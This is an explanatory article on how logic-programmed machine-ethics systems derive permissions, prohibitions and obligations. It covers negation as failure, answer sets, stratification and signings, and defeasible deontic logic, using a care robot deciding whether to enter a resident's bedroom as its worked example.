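# How New Facts Change What a Logic-Programmed Ethics System Permits

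## How does a logic program decide that an act is permitted?

Researchers in machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence, try to build moral and legal limits into what machines do. Some of their systems learn these limits from examples. Others are logic programs, in which a person writes facts and if-then rules, and a computer derives from them a verdict on whether an act is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. This approach appeals to people who have to check such systems, because they can follow the derivation of a verdict line by line.

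Many of these programs treat an act as permitted when the computer cannot derive a prohibition against it. The verdict depends on what is missing from the program as well as what is in it, so one new fact can change the verdict without any change to the rules. The reason is that the word "not" has two different meanings in a logic program.

### Facts, rules and derivation

A logic program consists of rules of this form:

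`h :- b1, ..., bm, not c1, ..., not cn.`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part on the left of `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part on the right is its body. The letters stand for atoms, which are simple statements such as "it is night". A rule with no body is a fact. From the fact `night.` and the rule `quiet_hours :- night.` a computer derives `quiet_hours`, which it could then use in the body of another rule.

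A logic program uses a rule only to derive its head from its body. If the rule says that quiet hours are in force when it is night, and quiet hours are not in force, a logician would conclude that it is not night. A logic program with only this rule does not draw that conclusion. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, who shaped much of the field's theory, explained this by treating rules as inference rules rather than as conditionals. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler, 2024) collects their remarks on this distinction.

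A program's fact base is the set of facts it has at a given time. Usually, a programmer writes the rules once. The facts may come from sensors, records or users, and they change by the hour.

### Two kinds of "not"

The earliest logic programs had no negation, so no negative conclusions followed from them. In 1975 the Marseille developers of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, added negation as failure, which treats "not p" as true if the attempt to derive p fails. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, recount that this inference was unsound by the logic of the time, since the rules did not entail the negative statements, but that programmers found many uses in which the "unsound" conclusions were plainly right.

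In *Logic Programming Negation*, Fodor gives the example of a train timetable that lists a daily train from Stony Brook to New York at 9:10. The timetable doesn't state that no train leaves at 9:11, but travellers can infer this because it lists all the trains. In the late 1970s, in work on databases, Raymond Reiter named this condition the closed-world assumption, by which whatever is not stated or derivable is false. Keith Clark proposed a related account for logic programs, which artint.info's textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* follows. Clark assumed that the rules given for an atom are all the rules there are for it, so "if" amounts to "if and only if", and an atom that heads no rule is false.

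Negation as failure is harmless when the program settles every question in some area, because a failure to derive p then shows that p is false. Otherwise, `not p` means only that p could not be derived. Denecker and colleagues stress that the mathematics does not determine which reading is correct. Two programmers can run the same program, get the same output and interpret it in entirely different ways. This is troubling in an ethics program, where `not emergency` could mean that there is no emergency or that nobody has reported one.

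Gelfond and Lifschitz's remedy, in a 1991 article, was to add a second negation. Explicit negation, written `-p`, states that p is false, and it holds only if the program contains `-p` as a fact or derives it from a rule with `-p` as its head. A query about p now has three possible answers: yes if p is derivable, no if `-p` is, and unknown if neither is. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the unknown case `not p` is true but `-p` is not. When `-p` holds, `not p` also holds in any consistent program, so explicit negation is the stronger of the two.

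Explicit negation has several names in the literature. Gelfond and Lifschitz called it "classical negation", a name that Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski considered unfortunate in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false. If an employer hires the qualified and rejects the unqualified, classical negation would require every applicant to be hired or rejected at once. Explicit negation allows for a third group, applicants whose qualifications are still unclear and who should be interviewed.

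A programmer can still have the closed-world assumption by writing it as a rule:

`-p :- not p.`

With this rule, the two negations of p are interchangeable in the bodies of other rules. The programmer can include the rule for only some statements, for instance closing the world for trains in the timetable but not for trains on the track.

### The railway crossing

Trains on the track are the subject of the standard illustration, which Gelfond and Lifschitz credit to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Schweimeier and Schroeder, in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, date its first publication to a conference paper of 1990, a year before the journal article. The example concerns a school bus which, in the wording they quote, "may cross the railway tracks under the condition that there is no approaching train". There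 are two obvious ways to turn this into a rule:

`cross :- not train.`

`cross :- -train.`

The two sound alike in English, but they give opposite results when the fact base contains no information about trains. Otherwise, they give the same result.

| What the fact base contains | `cross :- not train.` | `cross :- -train.` |
|---|---|---|
| `train` | no crossing | no crossing |
| `-train` | cross | cross |
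| neither | cross | no crossing |

The bottom row is the dangerous one because the program permits the bus to cross when it doesn't know whether a train is coming, whatever the reason. In Schweimeier and Schroeder's example, something blocks the driver's view, so the program cannot derive that a train is coming, `not train` succeeds, and the bus goes. Alferes and colleagues make the same complaint about a driver who "did not bother to look around at all". *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes a version with track sensors, in which a broken sensor that sends no signal has the same effect as an empty track.

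The rule with `-train` is safer, but it leaves open where `-train` is to come from. Nobody ever sees the absence of a train as such. Schweimeier and Schroeder's own program derives it like this:

`-train :- not train, wear_glasses.`

The program still uses negation as failure, but one step earlier, in the rule that derives `-train`. That rule now also requires a positive fact about the driver's eyesight. This is an improvement, but how much it helps depends on how well that fact shows that the driver would see a train. If a driver wears glasses but has a blocked view, the rule still derives `-train`.

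The same program contains a prohibition with the burden of proof turned round, `-cross :- not -train.` Here the driver must not cross unless somebody has established that the track is clear. Caution of this sort has a price, since a bus that can never establish `-train` never gets across. João Leite's version of the example, which *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) repeats, has a way out. It tells the traveller to cross on `-train`, to wait on `train`, and to do something else when the fact base is silent:

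`listen :- not train, not -train.`

This rule treats "unknown" as a separate situation and assigns it a suitable act. The rule also matters after a train has passed. Another train may be behind it, so its passing doesn't justify asserting `-train`. Instead, `train` should be removed from the fact base without a replacement, so that the traveller goes back to listening.

### Answer sets

When a program contains only one `not`, it is easy to see whether a derivation fails. With several, the reasoning can become circular, because whether `not p` holds depends on what else follows from the program, and what follows depends on which `not` conditions hold. In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz dealt with this by guessing a set of conclusions and then checking it against the program.

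The test for an answer set starts with a guessed set of conclusions, X. It removes every rule with a condition `not c` where c is in X, because that condition fails if X is right. It then deletes the remaining `not` conditions, because they are met if X is right. The resulting program has no negation as failure, so ordinary derivation gives one definite set of conclusions. If that set is exactly X, then X is an answer set (the older name is "stable model"). Informally, an answer set is a set of beliefs that the rules support without circularity. Lierler quotes the principle behind it, "Believe nothing you are not forced to believe," from a textbook by Gelfond and Kahl.

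Some programs have more than one answer set. The rules `e :- not f.` and `f :- not e.` have two, {e} and {f}. The rule `p :- not p.` on its own has none, because leaving p out forces it in, and putting it in removes its only support. A cautious user will accept only sceptical conclusions, meaning those that hold in every answer set. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a program has no answer sets, any statement vacuously holds in all of them. An ethics program with no answer sets would therefore have both "permitted" and "forbidden" among its sceptical conclusions, so a user has to check first that an answer set exists. The well-founded semantics, another way to interpret these programs, gives every program exactly one result and may leave atoms in loops like those above undefined.

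Bao and colleagues note that these readings can disagree only if the program contains a loop, meaning that some atom depends on itself, directly or through other rules. Anyone who gives looping rules to a language model instead of a solver should state which reading they mean. The prompts in Bao and colleagues' main test did this, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly, while three smaller open-weight models scored between 31 and 74 percent, depending on the model and the reading.

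Reasoning is monotonic when adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the premises T are part of a larger set T′, whatever follows from T also follows from T′. Classical deduction is monotonic, and so are logic programs without `not`. Negation as failure makes reasoning nonmonotonic, whether or not the program has loops. Denecker and colleagues explain that an addition to the program may make some atom A derivable, and then `not A` fails, along with any conclusion that had no other support. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, trace the study of nonmonotonic reasoning to attempts to capture common sense, which also requires people to draw conclusions on incomplete evidence and withdraw some of them later.

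### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The terms for verdicts come from deontic logic, the logic of norms. An act is obligatory when the norms require it, and forbidden when they require that it not be done. People may act against either verdict. In Gupta and colleagues' example, people who leave parking fines unpaid are still obligated to pay them.

"Permitted" has two senses. An act is weakly permitted if the program cannot derive a prohibition against it. It is strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it, such as a rule in a care plan that the night nurse may enter a resident's room at any hour. Gupta and colleagues use the weak sense, defining permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary. They write `not -p` to express that p is permissible when `-p` does not follow.

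### A care robot at a bedroom door

An invented example puts these pieces together. A care robot stands outside a resident's bedroom, and three rules govern whether it may go in:

```
forbidden(enter) :- private, not emergency.
permitted(enter) :- not forbidden(enter).
obligatory(enter) :- emergency, not responder_present.
```

The rule for `forbidden(enter)` protects privacy: if the room is private at the moment and no emergency is derivable, the robot must stay out. The rule for `obligatory(enter)` sends it in when there is an emergency and no sign that a responder is already there. Between them stands the rule that turns silence into permission. It does have `permitted(enter)` as its head, but its only condition is that no prohibition is derivable, so the permission it yields is a weak one. It has the same shape as `cross :- not train.`

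The solver, the software that computes answer sets, treats `forbidden` and `permitted` as labels with no built-in meaning. Only the rule for `permitted(enter)` connects them, and without it the program would never derive any permission. The atoms `private`, `emergency` and `responder_present` are not the head of any rule, so they hold only if the fact base includes them. The program does not use explicit negation.

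Suppose now that the fact base is empty, perhaps because the robot has just started up and no sensor or member of staff has supplied any facts. The prohibition needs both `private` and `not emergency`. The second condition is met, but `private` is not among the facts and no rule produces it, so the computer cannot derive `forbidden(enter)`. Hence `not forbidden(enter)` succeeds, and the computer derives `permitted(enter)`. It cannot derive `obligatory(enter)`, because the obligation needs `emergency`, which is also missing.

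The guess-and-check test gives the same result. Guess X = {`permitted(enter)`}. None of the atoms that stand after a `not` is in X, so every rule survives, and with the `not` conditions deleted the program becomes:

```
forbidden(enter) :- private.
permitted(enter).
obligatory(enter) :- emergency.
```

From this the computer derives only `permitted(enter)`, which matches the guessed set. No atom in the program depends on itself, so this is the only answer set, and the well-founded semantics gives the same result. When the fact base is empty, the robot is therefore permitted but not obliged to enter the bedroom.

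## How can one new fact withdraw a permission or create an obligation?

When its fact base is empty, the care robot may enter the bedroom, because nothing in the program leads to a prohibition. Three facts used in the rules could change this: `private`, `emergency` and `responder_present`. Suppose they arrive one at a time, in that order, while the rules stay the same.

### Three facts arrive

The guess-and-check test for answer sets determines the verdict at each step. In *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic*, Turner calls the simplified program in that test the reduct. It consists of the rules that remain under the guess X, with their `not` conditions removed. Facts have no `not` conditions, so they appear unchanged in every reduct.

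First, a member of staff closes the bedroom door and the system adds `private.` to the fact base. The old verdict can serve as a guess: X = {`private`, `permitted(enter)`}. None of the atoms that stand after a `not` is in X, so all the rules survive in shortened form:

```
private.
forbidden(enter) :- private.
permitted(enter).
obligatory(enter) :- emergency.
```

This reduct yields `forbidden(enter)`, which is not in X, so the guess fails. The guess X = {`private`, `forbidden(enter)`} does better. It contains `forbidden(enter)`, so the rule for permission drops out:

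```
private.
forbidden(enter) :- private.
obligatory(enter) :- emergency.
```

The computer now derives exactly the guessed set. The robot must stay out. No rule explicitly withdraws its permission to enter, but the permission's only condition, `not forbidden(enter)`, now fails.

Next, a fall sensor goes off and the system adds `emergency.` The set that passes the test is {`private`, `emergency`, `permitted(enter)`, `obligatory(enter)`}, with this reduct:

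```
private.
emergency.
permitted(enter).
obligatory(enter) :- emergency.
```

The prohibition rule is removed because `emergency` is in the guessed set. A single fact has lifted the prohibition, restored the permission and created an obligation, although the room is still private.

Finally, a nurse reaches the resident and the system adds `responder_present.` This fact also removes the obligation rule from the reduct, which now consists of the three facts and `permitted(enter).`, so the robot may go in but no longer has to.

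| Fact base | Forbidden? | Permitted? | Obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | yes | no |
| `private` | yes | no | no |
| `private`, `emergency` | no | yes | yes |
| `private`, `emergency`, `responder_present` | no | yes | no |

The top and bottom rows show the same verdict for different reasons. In the top row no fact triggers the privacy rule, and in the bottom row the emergency blocks it. If the system deleted `emergency` from the last fact base, the robot would have to stay out again.

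The order in which the facts arrive affects the intermediate results but not the final one. If the nurse is already there when the fall sensor goes off, the fact base goes from {`private`, `responder_present`} straight to the bottom row, and the robot is never obligated to enter.

### Counting the "not"s

Adding `private` withdrew the permission and adding `emergency` restored it because their paths to the verdict cross different numbers of `not`s. A path leads from a fact to the head of a rule that has the fact in its body, then to the head of a rule that has that head in its body, and so on up to the verdict. The path from `private` to `permitted(enter)` goes through `forbidden(enter)` and crosses one `not`. The path from `emergency` also goes through `forbidden(enter)` but crosses two, because the prohibition requires `not emergency`.

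Counting "not"s gives a general rule for stratified programs, in which no atom depends on itself through a `not`. In *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, Brass (2022) calls a program stratified if one can assign its predicates (the names of its atoms without their arguments) to numbered levels so that the head of each rule is at least as high as the plain conditions in the body and strictly higher than the conditions under `not`. In the care-robot program, the three facts can go on level 0, `forbidden` and `obligatory` on level 1, and `permitted` on level 2. A stratified program has exactly one answer set, which a computer can build from the bottom level up.

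Suppose that someone adds a fact to a stratified program. If there is no path from the fact to a verdict, the verdict stays as it was. Otherwise:

- If every path crosses an even number of "not"s, the fact can add the verdict but cannot remove it. Zero counts as even.
- If every path crosses an odd number, the fact can remove the verdict but cannot add it.
- If some paths are even and others odd, the fact can do either, depending on the rest of the fact base.

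For the care robot the counts are:

| New fact | `forbidden(enter)` | `permitted(enter)` | `obligatory(enter)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `private` | 0, can only add | 1, can only remove | no path |
| `emergency` | 1, can only remove | 2, can only add | 0, can only add |
| `responder_present` | no path | no path | 1, can only remove |

The entries limit what a new fact can change, and it may change nothing. For example, adding `private` when an emergency is already recorded does not change any verdict.

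The proof follows the levels. Let M be the answer set before the new fact f arrives, and M′ the answer set afterwards. There are two claims to prove together:

1. If no path from f to v is odd, and v is in M, then v is in M′.
2. If no path from f to v is even, and v is in M′, then v is in M.

We assume that both claims hold for all lower levels. To prove claim 1 for v, we consider the rule that put v into M. An atom c under `not` in its body cannot have an even path from f, because the extra `not` would turn it into an odd path to v. Since c is on a lower level and was not in M, claim 2 implies that it is not in M′ either, so `not c` still succeeds. A plain condition b cannot have an odd path from f, because that path would continue to v. If b is on a lower level, claim 1 implies that it is in M′. If b is on the same level, the computer derived it before v, so applying this argument to the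 atoms in the order they were derived shows that b is in M′ before we reach v. All the conditions of the rule therefore still hold, and v is in M′.

The proof of claim 2 is the same with M and M′ exchanged, except that it must also handle the case where the rule that put v into M′ is the new fact itself. In that case v is f, and claim 2 does not apply because f reaches itself by a path with zero "not"s, an even number.

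Mixed paths are easy to create by accident. Suppose that the care home adds a sensible rule to keep the robot out of a responder's way:

`forbidden(enter) :- emergency, responder_present.`

Two paths now lead from `emergency` to `forbidden(enter)`, one with no `not` and one with a single `not`. If the fact base is {`private`}, adding `emergency` lifts the prohibition. If it is {`responder_present`}, adding `emergency` creates one. If it contains both facts, the robot is forbidden to enter before and after `emergency` is added, but for different reasons.

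Whether a dependence is even or odd can also depend on whether it is traced between predicates or between individual atoms. *On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maher, 2021) defines even and odd dependence between predicates and notes that the definitions work equally well between atoms. Suppose that a robot must not enter once a responder is present, and must not leave until one is. The predicate `responder_present` then has both an even and an odd path to `forbidden`. Tracing the dependence between atoms is more useful here, because it shows that `responder_present` can only add `forbidden(enter)` and can only remove `forbidden(leave)`.

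### Restricted monotonicity

A designer may want some conclusions to hold even when certain facts are added, although the program is nonmonotonic overall. Lifschitz (1993), in *Restricted Monotonicity*, argued that this is often reasonable. Problems in knowledge representation can form a family whose members differ only in what they assume about the domain. Each extra assumption narrows the class of domains described, so the set of conclusions true in all of them should grow. Lifschitz called the corresponding formal property restricted monotonicity and urged researchers to verify it for the solutions they propose.

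Baral, in *Knowledge representation, reasoning and declarative problem solving with Answer sets*, gives a formal definition. Choose a set F of facts that might be added and a set C of conclusions to protect. Write Cn(P) for the sceptical conclusions of a program P, those that hold in all its answer sets. Then P has restricted monotonicity with respect to F and C if, whenever A ⊆ B ⊆ F,

Cn(P ∪ A) ∩ C ⊆ Cn(P ∪ B) ∩ C.

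Adding facts from F never removes a conclusion in C. The original care-robot program has this property if F contains only `emergency` and C contains the permission and the obligation, but not if F contains `private` and C contains the permission.

Lifschitz's argument applies best to conclusions that describe the domain. But a weak permission is the failure to derive a prohibition, and there is no general reason why it should survive new information. Requiring that reports of danger never remove a prohibition would make more sense for an ethics program.

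Turner (1993), in *A Monotonicity Theorem for Extended Logic Programs*, supplied a condition for restricted monotonicity that depends only on the form of the rules. It uses a signing, a notion that Maher credits to Kunen. A signing divides the atoms of a program into two sides. In every rule, the head and the plain conditions must be on one side, and the conditions under `not` must be on the other. The original care-robot program has a signing:

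- `private`, `responder_present` and `forbidden(enter)` are on one side.
- `emergency`, `permitted(enter)` and `obligatory(enter)` are on the other.

As Baral presents the theorem, adding facts from one side of a signed program preserves every sceptical conclusion on that side and creates no new ones on the other. So no number of facts from the side of `private` can give the robot a permission or an obligation to enter.

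Unlike the even-odd rule above, Turner's theorem doesn't need a stratified program. It covers loops such as `e :- not f.` and `f :- not e.`, with e on one side of the signing and f on the other. But the whole program must have a signing. With the even-odd rule, one only has to count the paths between a single fact and a single verdict, so mixed paths elsewhere in the program don't matter.

Maher shows that a computer can look for a signing in time proportional to the size of the program. It gives some predicate a plus or a minus, then passes the same sign along each plain dependency and the opposite sign across each `not`. If a predicate receives both signs, there is no signing. The care home's extra rule about responders prevents a signing because `emergency` would need both the same sign as `forbidden(enter)` and the opposite one. Maher observes that many programs without a signing have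 one when some supporting predicates are left out. The question arose in practice, when translating a defeasible logic into a logic program.

Turner's theorem also covers new rules, and Baral applies it to them in a puzzle about shooting a turkey. The turkey is alive at the start, and nobody knows whether the gun is loaded. Someone fires, and the turkey is still alive. People conclude that the gun was not loaded, but the program cannot, because its rules only allow reasoning forwards in time. Baral adds four rules for reasoning backwards, and the enlarged program derives that the gun was not loaded. The theorem guarantees that the enlarged program keeps every earlier conclusion about what holds and what does not.

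The turkey program contains explicit negation, and Baral uses a weaker version of the theorem for such programs. This version guarantees that conclusions on the side of the additions survive, but it doesn't rule out new conclusions on the other side. Even this guarantee can hold trivially, because a program that derives both p and `-p` entails every statement, including all its earlier conclusions and their opposites.

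### Storing a conclusion can cancel another

Some systems store what they have derived, so that they need not derive it again. It seems that this could do no harm, since the stored conclusion followed from the program anyway. Under answer sets, however, it can remove a different conclusion. Take this program:

```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
p :- not p.
p :- a.
```

The first two rules set up a choice between a and b. The third rule excludes any set in which p has no other support, and only a can provide that support. The single answer set is therefore {a, p}. The set {b, p} fails because its reduct yields b but not p. If `p.` is added as a fact, p no longer depends on a. The set {b, p} then becomes an answer set alongside {a, p}, so a is no longer a sceptical conclusion.

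The rules can be read deontically if a is an obligation on the care robot to call a nurse, b is an obligation to wait, and p means that the resident's care is covered. The third rule requires that care be covered somehow, and the fourth counts it as covered if the robot has to call a nurse, so the robot must call. If the system then stores "care is covered" as a fact, waiting becomes just as acceptable as calling, and the program no longer requires the call. This is the right result if the fact came from a nurse in the room. But if it came from the program's own output, care was covered only because the robot was going to call, and now the robot might not call.

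The property that fails here is cautious monotony: adding a sceptical conclusion to a program as a fact should not remove any other. Turner illustrates the failure with a shorter program by Jürgen Dix, from 1991:

```
a :- not b.
b :- c, not a.
c :- a.
```

It has one answer set, {a, c}. With `c.` as a fact it gains {b, c}, and a is no longer sceptical.

Storing a sceptical conclusion as a fact can remove other sceptical conclusions but cannot add any. Turner notes that if an atom belongs to an answer set, that set remains an answer set when the atom becomes a fact. Storing the conclusion therefore cannot eliminate any answer set, though it may introduce new ones. Logicians call the guarantee that storing adds no conclusions "cut". A semantics with both cut and cautious monotony is cumulative, which means that storing conclusions does not change what follows from the program.

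Turner proved that cautious monotony holds for order-consistent programs. For a finite program, order-consistency means that no atom depends on itself through an odd number of `not`s. Neither program above is order-consistent. In the first, p depends on itself through one `not`. In Dix's, a depends on `not b`, b depends on c, and c depends on a, so a also depends on itself through one `not`. All stratified programs and all signed programs are order-consistent.

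The proof splits an order-consistent program into layers, each of which has a signing. Dung showed that the sceptical conclusions of a signed program are exactly the atoms that are true under the well-founded semantics. In any program, adding the atoms that are true under the well-founded semantics as facts leaves the answer sets unchanged. Turner credits this result to John Schlipf and describes it as important in automated solvers. It also means that a system that stores its conclusions can safely store any atom the well-founded semantics makes true, even if its program is not order-consistent.

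Dix compared many semantics on these properties, and Apt and Bol report the results. The well-founded semantics and two of its extensions, WFS′ and WFS⁺, satisfy rationality, a condition stronger than cautious monotony. Under rationality, adding an atom can remove a conclusion only if the program already implied that the atom was false. Two other extensions, EWFS and the O-semantics, are cautious but not rational, and EWFS does not satisfy cut. Another extension, GWFS, is not cautious.

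The well-founded semantics does this partly by drawing fewer conclusions. In the nurse example it leaves a, b and p all undefined, so the robot has no obligation to call that could later disappear. Apt and Bol consider this caution a drawback. If a program offers a choice between p and q, and r follows from either, the well-founded semantics still leaves r undefined, although people would accept r.

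Rationality also does not guarantee that the care robot keeps its permission when `private` is added. The program had concluded that `private` was false because it could not derive it, and rationality does not cover new facts that contradict an earlier conclusion.

Cautious monotony compares two programs with otherwise identical facts, so it guarantees nothing about what happens when the facts change again. The care-robot program is stratified, so at the start the system could store `permitted(enter).` as a fact without changing any conclusion. But if `private` were then added, the program would derive `forbidden(enter)` while the stored permission remained, and the robot would be both permitted and forbidden to enter.

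### No answer set at all

A new fact can do worse than change a verdict. Suppose that the care home extends the original three rules with a quarantine rule and a safeguard against contradictory orders:

```
forbidden(enter) :- quarantine.
:- obligatory(enter), forbidden(enter).
```

The second line is a constraint, which is a rule without a head. It rules out any answer set in which its whole body holds, so no accepted answer set can contain both an obligation for the robot to enter and a prohibition on entering.

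With `private` and `emergency` in the fact base, the robot is permitted and obliged to enter, as before. Then a test result comes in and the system adds `quarantine.` The emergency lifts the privacy prohibition but not the quarantine one, so the program derives `forbidden(enter)`. It still derives `obligatory(enter)`, since no responder has arrived. The only candidate answer set contains both, and the constraint rejects it. The program has no answer set because it contains two conflicting norms and doesn't rank them.

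Without the constraint this could not have happened, because the program would have been stratified. The constraint is shorthand for a rule with an odd loop:

`clash :- obligatory(enter), forbidden(enter), not clash.`

The loop has no effect unless the robot is both obliged and forbidden to enter. Once both verdicts are derivable, `clash` behaves like `p` in `p :- not p.` By then, the designer may have run the program for months without seeing any sign of the problem.

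Reading "no answer set" as "no prohibition" would be a serious mistake. Suppose the robot's control software queries the solver to check whether `forbidden(enter)` is in any answer set. The result is no, because there are no answer sets. If the software treats this as permission to enter, it applies negation as failure a second time, outside the program, to a computation that found no answer set. Yet the program contains `quarantine` as a fact, and the quarantine rule leads directly from it to a prohibition.

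Asking for sceptical conclusions is no safer, because `permitted(enter)` and `forbidden(enter)` both hold vacuously when there are no answer sets. Whether the robot enters would then depend on which of them the programmer chose to query. The software should treat the verdict as undetermined when no answer set exists.

The breakdown also removes the program's other verdicts, including any unrelated to the quarantine, such as whether the robot may recharge its battery or answer a call from the room next door. Apt and Bol remark that local "impossibilities" easily destroy the stable model semantics in this way, and that some three-valued alternatives are more robust because they leave only the affected atoms unknown. With the constraint written out as the rule for `clash`, the well-founded semantics would leave `clash` undefined and keep the other conclusions, including that the robot must enter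 and that it must not. An operator could then see which two norms conflict.

When a nurse reaches the resident and the system adds the fact `responder_present.`, the obligation lapses, the constraint no longer applies, and the program has a single answer set again. In the earlier sequence the nurse's arrival left the robot free to enter, but this time the robot must stay out because the quarantine still holds.

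## Does it matter whether a permission rests on silence or on a rule?

The quarantine left the care robot's program without an answer set because the program did not rank the quarantine against the emergency. Defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based logic of obligation and permission, lets the author of the rules rank them and also has rules that grant permissions. A permission granted by a rule is strong, and it reacts differently to new facts than the robot's permissions so far, which have all been weak.

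### How one rule defeats another

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of the logic with facts, rules and a superiority relation that makes some rules stronger than others. Most rules are defeasible, meaning their conclusions normally follow but a contrary rule may defeat them. Each defeasible rule introduces either an obligation or a permission. The logic also has defeaters, which can block an obligation but support no conclusion of their own.

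Two defeasible rules are enough for the care robot:

```
r1: private   =>O -enter
r2: emergency =>P enter
r2 > r1
```

The arrow `=>O` introduces an obligation and `=>P` a permission. A prohibition on entering is an obligation of `-enter`. The last line makes r2 stronger than r1.

A rule is applicable if all its conditions hold. Ordinary conditions such as `private` must be in the fact base, while conditions about obligations and permissions need a proof. If a condition fails, the logic discards the rule. To prove that an act q is obligatory, one goes through these steps:

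1. If the fact base already contains the obligation, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, check that the fact base contains no contrary obligation, no contrary permission and no statement that q is not obligatory.
3. Find an applicable obligation rule for q.
4. Go through all the rules for `-q`, including permissive rules and defeaters. Either discard each one because a condition fails, or find a stronger applicable rule for q. Against a permissive rule or a defeater, the stronger rule must be an obligation rule.

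The stronger rule in step 4 need not be the rule from step 3, so several rules can defeat the opposition as a team.

A proof of strong permission is similar, but only obligation rules can oppose it, and a stronger rule of any type can defeat them. Permissive rules never conflict with each other, so the robot can be permitted both to enter and to stay out.

When the fact base is empty, neither rule is applicable and the robot is weakly permitted to enter. When the system adds `private`, r1 becomes applicable. The logic discards r2, the only rule against it, because `emergency` is missing, so the robot is prohibited from entering and loses its weak permission. When the system then adds `emergency`, r2 becomes applicable too. The proof of the prohibition now fails at step 4, because no obligation rule for `-enter` is stronger than r2. The proof of permission succeeds because r2 is stronger than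 r1, so the robot may enter again, this time under a rule that permits it.

In the original program, the emergency exception was the condition `not emergency` inside the privacy rule. Here the exception is a separate rule, so a designer can add exceptions without editing the prohibition. In both versions, the prohibition stands if nobody has reported the emergency.

Australian credit law has the same structure. Section 29 of the National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues write it like this, with r2 stronger than r1:

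```
r1:                =>O -credit_activity ⊗ civil_penalty
r2: credit_licence =>P credit_activity
```

The sign ⊗ introduces a fallback duty that applies if someone breaches the first one. Adding the fact `credit_licence` removes the prohibition and the penalty with it.

The formal definition of a breach contains a closed-world assumption, under which a duty is breached unless the fact base records that the person fulfilled it. An empty fact base lacks `-credit_activity`, so a person about whom nothing is known owes the penalty. Adding `-credit_activity` cancels the penalty.

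### Three ways to permit an act

Governatori and colleagues distinguish weak permission from two kinds of strong permission, one expressed by a defeater and the other by a permissive rule. They also explain why an exception should not take the form of an obligation. Suppose drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights. If a stronger rule obliged them to make one where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign, every driver who reached the sign would have to turn round.

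A defeater or a permissive rule avoids this. If air pollution leads to a weekend ban on private cars, either can lift it in an emergency without obliging anyone to drive. The two work almost identically in proofs, but only a permissive rule can list several permissions in order of preference. Governatori and colleagues find such a list in the US Copyright Act, which entitles a copyright owner to actual damages or, instead, to statutory damages. A later permission takes effect only if the earlier ones fail. For example, a care plan might permit the robot to enter or, failing that, to speak through the door. A quarantine that removes the permission to enter then creates a permission to speak.

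In this logic, a strong permission implies a weak one, but not the reverse. Even a robot that is obliged to enter has only a weak permission to enter unless a rule grants a strong one. The difference matters when another rule depends on the permission, because a rule with the condition "entering is permitted" applies only if the permission is strong. If a weak permission should be enough, the rule's author has to write "staying out is not obligatory" instead.

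Weak permission also requires slightly more in defeasible deontic logic than in a logic program, because one has to prove that the contrary obligation fails. Suppose the only rule against entering applies if entry is already prohibited. A logic program treats the prohibition as false and permits entry. In defeasible deontic logic, the attempts to prove and to refute the prohibition are both circular, so neither succeeds and the robot has no weak permission to enter.

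### Where the distinction comes from

Early deontic logic had only one kind of permission. Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded the modern field with a 1951 paper, treated an act as permitted when its omission is not obligatory. In *Norm and Action* (1963) he distinguished weak from strong permission. Governatori and colleagues recount the dispute that followed. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that norms can permit in only one sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. Alf Ross and Norberto Bobbio regarded legal permissions as exceptions to obligations. Others thought strong permissions useless because they add nothing but indifference, a view Alchourrón and Bulygin rejected.

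When facts change, whether a permission still holds depends on whether it rests on silence or on a rule. The distinction is therefore useful even if Alchourrón and Bulygin are right that it is only descriptive.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed, defines several kinds of permission more finely. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x". Let G be the set of obligations and P the set of explicit permissions. Leaving technical details aside:

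- (a, x) is a negative permission if G does not yield (a, not x). This is weak permission.
- (a, x) is a static permission if it follows from G together with one of the permissions in P.
- (a, x) is a dynamic permission if adding the prohibition (a, not x) to G would forbid something that P explicitly permits.

Suppose P permits the robot to enter in an emergency, and G contains a norm that a robot obliged to leave the door shut must stay out. If someone now forbade the robot to open the door in an emergency, that prohibition and the norm in G would together forbid it to enter, provided the logic allows one norm's output to serve as another's input. Opening the door is therefore dynamically permitted, although no norm explicitly permits it. Such a permission limits the prohibitions that people can add later without contradicting P.

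Audun Stolpe added the notion of an exemption, in which the code contains a prohibition that has to be given up to respect an explicit permission. Governatori and colleagues consider the superiority relation a more natural way to express such exceptions.

### Which permission survives a new prohibition?

A permission that rests on silence ends as soon as an undefeated prohibition applies. In *Deontic Argumentation*, Governatori and Rotolo give an example from Italian law, which punishes public officers who intentionally sign forged documents. An officer who doesn't know a document is forged is weakly permitted to sign it, because the prohibition doesn't cover the case. Once the officer learns of the forgery, signing is forbidden.

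A strong permission can survive a new prohibition if its rule is stronger. Suppose that the care home's rules include the quarantine rule `r3: quarantine =>O -enter`, and the system adds `quarantine` to the fact base. The result depends on whether there is also an emergency, which makes the permissive rule r2 applicable:

| Ranking of r2 and r3 | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| r2 is stronger | forbidden | strongly permitted |
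| neither is stronger | forbidden | weakly permitted |
| r3 is stronger | forbidden | forbidden |

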